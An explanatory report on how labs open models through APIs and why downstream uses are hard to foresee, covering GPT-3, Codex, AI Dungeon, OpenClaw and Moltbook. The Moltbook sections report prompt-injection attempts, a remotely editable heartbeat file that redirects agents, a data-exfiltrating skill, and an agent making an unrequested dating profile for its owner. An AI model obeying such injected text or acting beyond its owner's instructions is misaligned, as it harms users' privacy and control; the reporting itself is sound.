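# Opening AI models to outside developers through an API, and why the resulting uses are hard to predict

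## What does a lab give outside developers when it opens a model through an API?

An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another and receives responses. A company that trains AI models (a lab) can use an API to give outsiders access to a model. The model stays on the lab's computers or a cloud company's, and an outside program sends it text and receives its output. The person or company that writes such a program is a downstream developer, and the product is a downstream application. The person who uses the product is the end user, who usually has no dealings with the lab.

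In June 2020, OpenAI, the lab that later made ChatGPT, opened an API of this kind for its GPT-3 language models (OpenAI, 2020). It described the API as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface, in contrast to AI systems designed for one use. Developers can use a language-model API to build a translator, a tutor or a search engine, while a translation API only gives them translation.

### One request from end to end

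Suppose a veterinary clinic puts a text box on its website. A dog owner types "My dog won't eat" and presses a button. The sentence goes first to the clinic's program, which a small software firm wrote. The program builds a request containing the name of a model, a secret key that identifies the account to bill, the owner's sentence, and instructions that the owner never sees. A complete request takes only a few lines of code in OpenAI's guide for developers.

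The lab's servers then run the model on the whole bundle, and the model gives some parts priority over others. OpenAI labels the developer's text and the end user's text separately and trains its models to put the developer's first. It compares the developer's text to a function in a programming language and the user's text to the function's arguments, the values it works on. The lab's own rules rank above both. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) instructs them to obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI also separates a fairly small set of hard rules, which nobody outside the company can switch off, from a larger set of defaults, which developers and users can change. So a model may decline a request in one application and fulfil the same request in another without malfunctioning in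 either.

The answer goes back to the clinic's program, which may show it to the owner, shorten it, check it, throw it away, or act on it without showing it to anyone.

The end user sees a text box and a reply, controls only the words typed in, and may not know which lab's model produced the reply. The developer sees the request, the output and what happened afterwards, and controls everything except the model and the lab's rules. The lab sees what passes through its servers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These logs may contain prompts and responses, but OpenAI does not train on them unless the developer opts in. The lab does not see the web page around the text box, and it cannot easily tell end users apart unless the developer attaches a safety identifier, normally a hash of a username or email address (a scrambled code that stays the same for each person).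 OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but does not require them.

Companies other than the developer and the lab can also be involved. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that sits between the developer and several labs and passes such codes along. If the application uses a tool that another company runs, that company also receives data and keeps it under its own policy.

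### What a developer can change

Now suppose a second developer uses the same model in an application for people learning Portuguese. The clinic's instructions read: "Turn what the owner writes into a list of symptoms for the vet. Never suggest a diagnosis." The language application's read: "Translate the sentence into Portuguese and explain one point of grammar." A learner types the same four words, "My dog won't eat". The vet receives a note that lists loss of appetite, duration unknown, while the learner receives "O meu cachorro não quer comer" and an explanation that "won't" expresses refusal here rather than the future. At the lab's end, the two products differ only by a sentence or two of instructions. Yet they share no customers and go wrong in different ways, since a missing symptom can hurt an animal and a wrong verb mostly causes embarrassment.

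Developers can also put worked examples into the prompt. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives a template for a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics. The developer's program places a few sample questions and answers before the end user's question. One sample is a question about a US presidential candidate, answered with a polite refusal. The model should follow the pattern and refuse other off-topic questions. Shevlane presents this as a hope, which seems right, since the developer finds out whether it works by trying it.

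Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than instructions do, because it trains the finished model further on the developer's own examples. It also carries a risk that instructions do not. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) warns that fine-tuning can override a model's safety training even when the developer means no harm. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company is phasing out fine-tuning on its platform. Organisations that had not recently run a fine-tuned model lost the ability to start new training jobs on July 2, 2026, and the remaining customers lose it on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

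Tools let an application take actions as well as produce text. The clinic's developer might describe the appointment calendar in the request. The model can then name the calendar and a time slot in its output, and the clinic's program makes the booking. The developer can also force the model to call a particular tool. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated steps, and it can turn one click by an end user into dozens of requests. Solaiman and colleagues note that some systems combine many calls to weaker models to match a stronger one, though research has found limits to the method. Scaffolds often run on the developer's machines, in which case the lab receives the separate requests and has to infer how they fit together.

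The developer is also responsible for much of the finished product's safety. OpenAI advises developers to make users log in, to limit how much they can type, to offer a fixed menu instead of a text box where possible, and to have a person review outputs before anyone relies on them. It presents most of these measures as recommendations.

### How API access differs from open weights and first-party products

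A lab can also make a model available in other ways. It can offer a first-party product, an application it builds and runs itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Or it can release open weights, letting anyone download the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders the ways to release a model in six levels, from closed to open: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open. With hosted access, people use the model through an interface on the lab's own servers, as with a first-party product. A fully open release includes the training data and other components as well as the weights. More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but make its risks harder for the maker to control. Solaiman says this ordering is a simplification.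 Staged release, for example, describes a pace, and a lab can open an API in stages too.

| | First-party product | API access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can build on the model | The lab's own staff | Anyone the lab accepts as a customer | Anyone who owns or rents the hardware |
| What the lab can see | Conversations, accounts and the interface around them | Requests and outputs, within its privacy agreements | Nothing that happens on other people's machines |
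| What the lab can take back | Any feature, any account, the whole product | A developer's access, sometimes one end user's, or the model itself | Very little once people have copies |

For the largest models, an API reaches people who could not afford to run downloaded weights themselves. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the graphics processors needed to run Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B would cost at least $200,000, even at reduced numerical precision. An outside company's API offered the same model for $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one). Renting machines lowers the upfront cost, and small models run on a personal computer. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that many of its developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering.

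API access differs most from open weights in that the lab can withdraw it. OpenAI can cut off a developer or, if the developer sends safety identifiers, block one end user and leave the rest of the application running. It can also retire a model, which ends access to it through the standard API. Solaiman and colleagues list among the drawbacks of APIs that the underlying model can change without notice. OpenAI partly addresses this by letting developers tie an application to a dated version of a model, but the dated versions expire too.

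All this control depends on keeping the weights secret. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days.

### The case for structured access, and the case against

Shevlane gives the fullest argument for keeping a model behind an interface. A model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A lab that runs the model on its own servers can let outsiders use it without giving them the file. Shevlane calls this structured access. It needs use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. It also needs controls on modification and reproduction, because otherwise a user could retrain the model or build a copy without the restrictions.

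Shevlane argues that a lab cannot release only the harmless part of the information, because whatever users need for good uses also serves bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code that makes it produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online had a complete chatbot, and the rest had one that could not reply. A lab also cannot take back information it has shared, which Shevlane considers serious because a technology's effects are so hard to forecast. This argument is stronger when uses are less predictable, since a lab that could list every use in advance could decide once whether to release the weights.

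The drawback of API access is that one company decides who gets which capabilities. Shevlane himself acknowledges that a lab with services to sell may choose badly and may not have to account for its choice. Solaiman adds that even when large companies share their systems, the people who shape those systems still work toward the company's interests. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that open weights would not spread this power anyway. Someone who downloads a model can use it freely but gets no say in how others use it. The weak would not necessarily gain most either, since an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. This is a good argument against the idea that downloads make AI democratic, but a weaker defense of structured access, because a lab cannot provide an independent check on itself and stays in charge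 until someone outside it sets rules.

The more concrete complaint is that API access limits outside study. Interpretability research, which examines a model's inner workings, often needs the weights. An ordinary API user gets mainly outputs, although EleutherAI, an open research collective, used its testing software to work out from them the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API. For deeper access, researchers need the lab's permission. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends common rules for granting it, partly because such programmes could entrench existing inequalities among researchers. OpenAI's first academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants in 2020, but OpenAI started with a very limited number and gave priority to research on fairness and representation. The topics the lab chose may have been sensible, but Solaiman and colleagues point out that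 selecting researchers by priority field can miss contributions that nobody foresaw. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the lab an analysis program, which the lab would run on the weights before returning the results. This would help, but researchers would still need the lab's agreement.

### Why labs sell access

In 2020, OpenAI said it was offering its models through an API partly to earn revenue for its research. It also wanted to make the models more widely available, since they were so large and expensive to run that few but bigger companies could otherwise have benefited. An API would also let it respond to misuse. OpenAI wrote that because it is "hard to predict the downstream use cases of our models", an API it could open gradually felt safer than a release it could not adjust.

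The remaining reason is to learn from how people use the model. At the launch, OpenAI said it would work with its partners to see what problems arise in real use. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that the company cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology, and that learning from real use is therefore a critical part of making later systems safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this policy iterative deployment.

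These are a seller's accounts of its own motives. Revenue and safety both favour an API over open weights, so the choice of an API doesn't show which mattered more. Learning from customers can conflict with selling to them, because some pay for privacy. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep these customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, so it can learn little from them.

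### Three senses of "unforeseen use"

When a lab says that it did not foresee a use, it can mean quite different things.

An *unlisted use* is one that the lab did not name beforehand. If a lab expects translation, summaries and customer support, then an application that drafts appeals against parking fines is an unlisted use, even though there is nothing strange about it. The lab may have no rule for such a use, which can slow its response to misuse. OpenAI has admitted that it took longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy.

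An *underrated use* is one that the lab named but did not expect to be common. The same lab might mention homework help, expect a few schools to try it, and then find that its traffic rises and falls with the school term.

A *capability surprise* is a use that the lab thought was beyond the model's abilities. For example, a lab might test its model on long calculations, see it fail, and rule out bookkeeping. A developer might then let the model write and run small programs, which do the calculations correctly. GPT-3 is a milder example. OpenAI said that outside applications had helped it discover new capabilities of the model.

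A lab would need different work to anticipate each of these uses. A longer list might have included parking appeals. Homework was already on the list, but the lab needed a better estimate of demand. The lab would have discovered the bookkeeping use only by testing the model with the kind of software that developers later built around it.

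## What did outside developers build, and how fast?

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it admitted them from a waiting list and approved each app before launch. Nine months later, OpenAI counted more than 300 apps using GPT-3. OpenClaw, a free program that an Austrian programmer published in November 2025, needed no approval. Within ten weeks, one of its users had launched a social network for AI programs.

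### What OpenAI expected GPT-3 to do

OpenAI's announcement of June 11, 2020 contains no real list of uses. OpenAI invited people to try the API on "virtually any English language task", which is too broad to predict much about what they would build. Its ideas about useful applications show up mainly in the demonstrations and the pilot customers. The company was more specific about the uses it would cut off: harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

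VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* described search without keywords, open conversation, summaries, tables with suggested categories, and a tool that turned plain English into Unix commands, the typed instructions that run many computers. It also described a demonstration that completed code from a function's name and comments. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) added translation, content generation and sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into favourable and hostile. *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous* (Hern, 2020) described commercial uses such as coding and data entry, and gave the example of a list of six companies in which the model fills in the missing stock tickers and founding dates.

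The pilot customers had narrower plans. According to TechHQ's *OpenAI launches the ‘API’*, Reddit was testing the API for content moderation, Casetext wanted to improve legal research, and a start-up called Latitude used it in a role-playing game. The list is fairly long for launch day, and it matches later uses better than OpenAI's talk of tools that are "hard to imagine today" would suggest.

### The first month of demonstrations

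Most developers had to wait for access, as invitations went out over the following weeks. By July 20, Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020) was reporting that the model had captivated the tech community. *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, lists what people had made by then, including an app that answers emails in the voice of a historical figure, another that picks colour scales to match an emoji, and a third that turns a film script into a short story. Francis Jervis had the model rewrite plain English as legal prose, and it turned a complaint about mould in a flat into a statement that the plaintiff's dwelling was "infested with toxic and allergenic mold spores". Other people asked for song lyrics, poems and fake facts about whales.

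Many of these were jokes, and few needed much work. The newsletter's author had a website that invented podcast episode titles. He had to retrain GPT-2, the earlier model, on each show's back catalogue, which took about half an hour on a rented graphics processor. With GPT-3 he pasted in some thirty real episodes, typed "Title:", and got new titles. When an idea takes a few minutes to try, people try a lot of them, including ones that no company would have put on a product plan.

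Some experiments were closer to ordinary work. *Generation Text*, a round-up of what the beta testers did, mentions a venture capitalist who used GPT-3 to help write an investment memo and a student who tested it on physics questions. It also mentions a designer, Jordan Singer, who connected GPT-3 to a graphics program so that a short description produced the code for a plug-in.

### Code, and the path to Codex

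The demonstrations that caused the most excitement produced code, and Singer's plug-in was one of them. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, got GPT-3 to lay out web pages from descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon". *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* describes his demonstration and quotes John Carmack, the programmer behind several early 3D games, who called the discovery that GPT-3 could code "almost accidental". A year later, The New York Times' *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code* reported that this ability had surprised even the researchers who built the system.

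OpenAI was working on code generation before outside developers demonstrated it. It showed code completion on launch day, a month before Shameem's web pages. Tech Monitor reported that day that the suggestions came from a model trained on thousands of open-source repositories (shared folders of program code) from GitHub, the site where programmers keep them. OpenAI had started collecting code on a large scale even earlier. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex, date the collection of their training data to May 2020, before the API opened.

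The paper traces the idea to OpenAI's own "early investigation of GPT-3". The researchers noticed that the model could write simple programs from Python docstrings, the short plain-English notes that describe what a piece of code should do. This excited them because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code. The paper is a company's account of its own discovery, published a year later, so it deserves some caution, but the launch demonstration and the May 2020 data both support it. The ability surprised OpenAI, but its own researchers discovered it. Outside developers showed how much an ordinary user could do with the general model and a few examples, and how many people wanted to do it. It is unclear how much their enthusiasm pushed OpenAI towards a product.

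To make Codex, Chen and colleagues gathered Python files from 54 million public repositories, filtered them to 159 gigabytes, and trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on them. GPT-3 had suggested the idea for Codex, and because it already handled English well, they expected that starting from it would help. Training did go faster, but to their surprise the finished models were no better than ones trained on code from scratch.

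They then needed a way to measure success. They wrote 164 programming problems by hand, because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones, and gave each problem several automatic tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all. On the first attempt, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one correct program for 70.2%. To estimate the chance of success within k attempts, the researchers generated n = 200 programs for a problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

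pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k picks are wrong. The final score is the average over all problems.

GPT-3's score of zero is compatible with the web pages of July 2020 because the two measure different things. Shameem described a layout and displayed what worked, while the test required complete Python functions with no errors. A lab would have dismissed GPT-3's coding uses if it had looked only at the test, and overestimated its programming ability if it had looked only at the demonstrations. The jump from 28.8% to 70.2% matters for developers too, because an application that can run tests and discard failures gets much better code out of the same model than one that shows its user the first answer.

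GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, used a version of OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI opened Codex to developers on August 10, 2021 (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub Copilot AI Improved, Offered as API*, 2021), fourteen months after launching the GPT-3 API. OpenAI said that Codex handled more than a dozen programming languages and could carry out simple commands, so developers could add a plain-English interface to existing software.

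### AI Dungeon

Latitude's game AI Dungeon is older than the API and started on GPT-2. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next, in the style of Dungeons & Dragons. According to IPS News' *OpenAI makes an all-purpose API for its text-based AI capabilities*, published at the launch, someone previously had to run a copy of a model for the game, but now the game could send the player's words through the API. So OpenAI knew from the first day that the API would be used for a text adventure.

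In the summer of 2020, when many developers were still waiting for an invitation to the API, AI Dungeon offered its subscribers a version that ran on GPT-3. Some players used it to test GPT-3's general abilities without applying to OpenAI. They set up a custom scenario, asked a factual question or requested an essay, and read the model's answer as the next turn of the story. Latitude tried to discourage this, among other things by having the older GPT-2 write the first reply in any custom scenario.

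When players can type anything into a game, it is hard to keep them from using it for other purposes. In the version of its launch Q&A dated September 2020, OpenAI wrote that applications that produce large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts are especially open to misuse, and that it considered this when deciding which applications to approve.

In April 2021, Latitude hurriedly built a filter for the game after OpenAI found that some players were using it to generate sexual stories involving children and pressed the company to stop them. The filter also blocked innocent text; mentioning an eight-year-old laptop could set it off. Players then learned that staff might read private stories that the filter had flagged, and a number of them cancelled their subscriptions. These players had no dealings with OpenAI, but its demand had changed a game they were paying for.

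### GPT-3 after nine months

On March 25, 2021, OpenAI reported more than 300 applications using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers, and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. It described a few of the applications at length, and most of those closely resemble something from launch day.

| At launch, June 2020 | By spring 2021 |
|---|---|
| Search without keywords | Algolia Answers, which finds the passage that answers a question in a publisher's archive |
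| Summaries | Viable, which condenses surveys and support chats into the main complaints |
| Conversation and games | AI Dungeon, and Lucy, a virtual character by Fable Studio who talked to guests at the 2021 Sundance film festival |
| Tables | A spreadsheet generator among OpenAI's sample prompts |
| Code completion | Web layouts and charts from written descriptions, with Codex on the way |
| No counterpart | Nutrition labels, emoji colour scales, letters from historical figures |

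Algolia's appearance in the showcase is unsurprising because it had been a pilot customer. Outside the showcase, slides from a May 2021 talk published by the GoldLab Foundation (2021) include odder examples, such as nutrition labels and mathematical typesetting, alongside the familiar search and storytelling. OpenAI thought the model had many undiscovered capabilities and asked developers to look for them in productivity tools, healthcare, climate science and education.

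### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. He renamed it several times, once because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a trademark complaint about the name Clawdbot. It has been called OpenClaw since January 30, 2026.

OpenClaw is an agent, a program that lets a language model take a series of actions instead of answering once. It is also a scaffold in the sense used earlier. The user installs it on a computer, connects it to a model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and gives it access to files, email, calendars and other accounts. The user then sends it requests through a messaging service such as Telegram or Signal. Small businesses and freelancers have used it to research prospective clients and check websites.

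*Form Without Function* (2026) describes the system's three main parts. A gateway manages connections and runs tools. Skills are text files that give the model instructions for particular jobs. A "heartbeat" wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist, whether or not the user has asked for anything. Other text files, including one named SOUL.md, store the user's preferences.

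Algolia and Latitude, two of GPT-3's first customers, each had an account with OpenAI, described their product to it and waited for approval. OpenClaw's users instead bring their own access to a model and can switch to a competitor's, so no lab can shut down the whole project by closing a single customer account, though labs have since placed limits on such programs. By March 2, 2026, 98 days after its first release, the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, which work like public bookmarks, and people had made 47,700 copies of the code to modify. Steinberger had by then announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the software.

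### Moltbook

On January 28, 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents may post, though people may watch. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports Schlicht's claim that he wrote none of the code and that his OpenClaw agent, itself a downstream application, built the forum.

An agent joins Moltbook by installing a skill with instructions to add Moltbook to its heartbeat. Every half hour after that, the agent downloads a file from Moltbook's server and follows the instructions in it, which are to look at the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. As *Form Without Function* puts it, "Whatever is in the executable heartbeat loop gets done." Anyone who can edit that file can therefore change what every participating agent does next.

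Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, counts more than 150,000 agents on the site in its first 72 hours and nearly 43,000 posts a day by January 31. The agents founded a mock religion around crustaceans, wrote manifestos against humanity and discussed their own consciousness. Screenshots spread worldwide, and Elon Musk saw in them the early stages of the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence escapes human control.

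Moltbook itself claimed 1.5 million agents after the same 72 hours, ten times Li's figure. Security researchers at Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned all of them, an average of 88 agents each. The site had no limit on registrations, and one researcher showed that a single agent could create hundreds of thousands of accounts.

*How do AI agents talk about science and research* (2026) reports that Moltbook had 2,852,409 agents and 1,772,183 posts on March 3, which means more than a million agents had never posted. Meta bought the site a week later. By June the site listed 2,895,874 agents, hardly more than in March, and described only 206,839 as verified by a human. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in February that Moltbook might be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not. The nearly flat agent count is consistent with his comment about Moltbook.

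Imitators appeared within weeks. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) cites an image board for agents, a site where agents do business, a shared pixel-art canvas and a collection of multiplayer games.

### How much of Moltbook did people write?

Moltbook is weak evidence of a new use of language models if people wrote the posts, and several findings suggest they did. 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that some of the most popular screenshots came from the accounts of human marketers or showed posts that did not exist.

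Li tried to measure the human share from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts it to post at irregular times. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. He counted agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous because they posted regularly, and attributed the irregular posting of those above 1.0 to human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between. None of the six most talked-about episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments.

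A natural experiment supports the measure. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, and a person then had to set up new credentials for each agent. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9% overall. Among the agents he classified, the figure was 54.8%, which is still much lower. But the owners who returned first were the attentive ones, and they did not necessarily dictate their agents' posts.

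The thresholds can also misclassify agents that post without human help, because the heartbeat only sets when an agent looks at the site, and the model may then decide not to post. Suppose such an agent posts at random on one visit in ten. The spread of its intervals, divided by their mean, is √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95, which Li would call ambiguous. To fall below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three visits in four. If its computer is also switched off at night, the figure can easily pass 1.0, which would class the agent as human-influenced. So 15.3% looks more like a minimum for the share of agents that post by themselves than an estimate of it.

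Timing can suggest who triggered a post but not whose idea it was, so an owner's idea can also be mistaken for the agent's. An owner can write "promote my cryptocurrency" into the agent's settings once and then let it post on a timer. Li found no significant link between an agent's timing and the signs of promotion in its posts. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the settings stay on the owner's machine, so outsiders can't check them.

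The evidence on interaction is firmer. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, and that hardly any conversation followed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society* (2026) found that the agents' writing changed little in response to feedback or to one another, and that no lasting leaders or shared points of reference emerged. Large numbers of agents did post on a forum by themselves, which was new at this scale, but they mostly didn't form the society that the screenshots seemed to show.

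### MoltMatch, security holes and Chinese restrictions

In February 2026 a computer science student, Jack Luo, discovered his OpenClaw agent had made him a dating profile. He had told it to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. The agent had found MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for their owners, and was already screening possible partners for him. Luo said the profile did not represent him properly. The news agency AFP looked at prominent profiles on the site and found at least one that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent.

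Luo did not expect the result, even though his agent did roughly what his instructions permitted. OpenClaw's broad access to accounts also creates risks when an outsider gives the instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides commands in text that a model will read, hoping it will obey them. Researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory counted 506 such attempts among about 22,600 posts and comments from Moltbook's first three days, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*. Cisco's security team tested a third-party OpenClaw skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. Moltbook's database exposed 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. The site fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz reporting it.

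In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing the risk of leaks and of agents deleting data. At the same time, several local governments announced support for companies that build on it, and Tencent and Z.ai launched their own services. OpenClaw's second major version, released on August 30, is easier to install but still does not automatically isolate untrusted code.

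### Which of these uses were unforeseen?

The three senses from the previous section sort these cases fairly well, though the answer for code depends on the date.

| Use | Sense | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple programs from GPT-3 | Capability surprise, then a named use | It surprised OpenAI's researchers, who had it in the launch demonstrations by June 2020 |
| Nutrition labels, emoji colours, letters from historical figures | Unlisted | Ordinary text tasks that the launch material did not mention |
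| Text adventures | Foreseen | Latitude was a launch customer |
| GPT-3's general abilities through a game | Unlisted | The players repurposed the product themselves |
| A personal agent with access to one's accounts | Probably underrated | The idea was familiar, the demand apparently was not |
| A social network for agents | Unlisted | Researchers had tried it with 25 simulated characters in 2023 |
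| A dating profile that nobody requested | Unlisted | Not even the owner expected it |

Underrated uses are the hardest to establish because labs rarely publish forecasts of demand to compare with the outcome. The evidence that OpenClaw was underrated is only indirect. OpenAI recruited OpenClaw's developer within twelve weeks of the program's first release. Microsoft's chief executive compared the program to a virus in February 2026, and by May his company was testing a product based on it. Companies that had expected this much demand would probably have had something similar ready.

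Only one entry in the table clearly involved an unexpected capability, and the lab discovered that one itself. The others needed known abilities, which someone combined with an audience or with access to new data. Moltbook looked like a second unexpected capability for about a week, until people examined who was posting. Two cases are too few for a general rule, and both are famous because they were unusual. They suggest that a lab could know its model's abilities quite well and still fail to foresee the products built with it.

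The cases also differ in how quickly a use could spread. Developers building on GPT-3 had to wait for an invitation and then for approval, and the 300 apps took nine months to appear. OpenClaw drew limited attention for its first two months. Then Moltbook reached six-figure registrations within three days of opening, because joining required only one text file and an agent that was already running.

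### What the counts leave out

OpenAI's figure of 300 counts applications rather than distinct uses. Two companies that summarise customer feedback count as two applications with the same use, while AI Dungeon counts as one application even though its players found several uses. The figure also excludes anything OpenAI had refused or not yet approved. Because OpenAI reviewed every application against its own idea of responsible use before it went into production, the more troubling proposals would be missing.

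The record also lacks failures, because people post screenshots of successes. Nobody tracked how many of the July 2020 demonstrations became products, or how many developers spent a weekend on an idea and gave up when the model could not do it. Those attempts would be good evidence of what GPT-3 was for. Without them, the model looks more capable and versatile than it seemed to the average person trying it.

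The word "applications" can mislead too. In September 2020 OpenAI wrote that its API had received "tens of thousands of applications", meaning requests for access rather than programs built with it. GitHub stars are an unreliable measure of use, since someone who stars a program may never install it, and Moltbook's registrations were even less reliable.

At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI said that 4 million developers had built with its models and that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute. In March 2021, the API generated 4.5 billion words a day, or about 6 billion tokens at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. By 2025, it was therefore processing about as many tokens in a minute as it had once generated in a day. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because the 2025 figure includes input as well as output. The 4 million developers presumably include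 people who made a few test requests and never came back.

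## Why can the lab not list the uses in advance?

A lab that opens an API knows roughly how good its model is, but much less about which jobs the model can do, and less still about which of those jobs people want done. The difficulty comes partly from how language models acquire abilities and partly from the developers, who add their own software, know their own trades, work without consulting one another, and build on each other's products.

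### What is hard to predict about the model

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe four features of large models: general performance improves smoothly with scale, specific abilities can appear abruptly, inputs are open-ended, and so are outputs. The researchers all worked at Anthropic, which sells access to such models.

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how far off the predictions are. When a lab increases model size, training data and computing power together, the loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The lab can therefore estimate a model's loss before training it. Models with lower loss also tend to do better on average across many tasks.

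That average can hide sudden jumps on particular tasks. GPT-3 came in several sizes, and no version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Addition is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so it can improve suddenly while the overall loss declines smoothly. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a particular day. They write, from experience rather than a count, that such jumps occur on a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

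Open-ended inputs matter more for an API because nobody learns that a language model can do a particular task until someone tries it on that task.

To demonstrate this, the researchers chose a task they think no language model should be used for, predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. A commercial program called COMPAS had already scored these people for risk, and the records show who did reoffend. The researchers gave the model 50 solved examples and a short description of a new defendant (age, sex, charge and criminal record), then asked whether this person would commit another crime within two years. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No". They also ran a version that included the defendant's race.

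Larger models predicted reoffending more accurately. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was 63% accurate, compared with 66% for COMPAS. The largest model also had a similar racial bias. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race, although in the second case the model wrongly flagged smaller shares of both groups than COMPAS did.

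Ganguli and colleagues warn that the records contain errors and that other measures of fairness exist. An accuracy of 63% is also unimpressive. Still, a general language model that nobody had built for the task came within three percentage points of a commercial product after 50 examples. The result does not depend on a sudden jump in ability. Anyone who thought to test for it could have found it, but the usual tests of language models did not cover this task.

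A smaller difficulty is that the model's outputs are open-ended, so they are hard to predict too. When the researchers asked an AI assistant to say something offensive, it listed offensive things that other AI systems had supposedly done, and got several details wrong. Such unexpected outputs affect how well an application works more than what people build.

### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

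*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In response, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the models.

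Their argument needs only a little mathematics. Suppose a model with N parameters has a loss per token of (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that the loss falls smoothly as N grows. Its chance of getting one token right is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which also changes smoothly. If an answer is L tokens long and counts only when every token is right, the chance of a correct answer is about p^L. (This treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true.) For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95 raises the score from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. Meanwhile the average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. The same outputs look like a sudden ability under one measure and like steady progress under the other.

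GPT-3's addition scores fit this explanation fairly well. If an answer has three digits and the errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. Per-digit accuracy still improved a lot, but someone tracking it would have had some warning.

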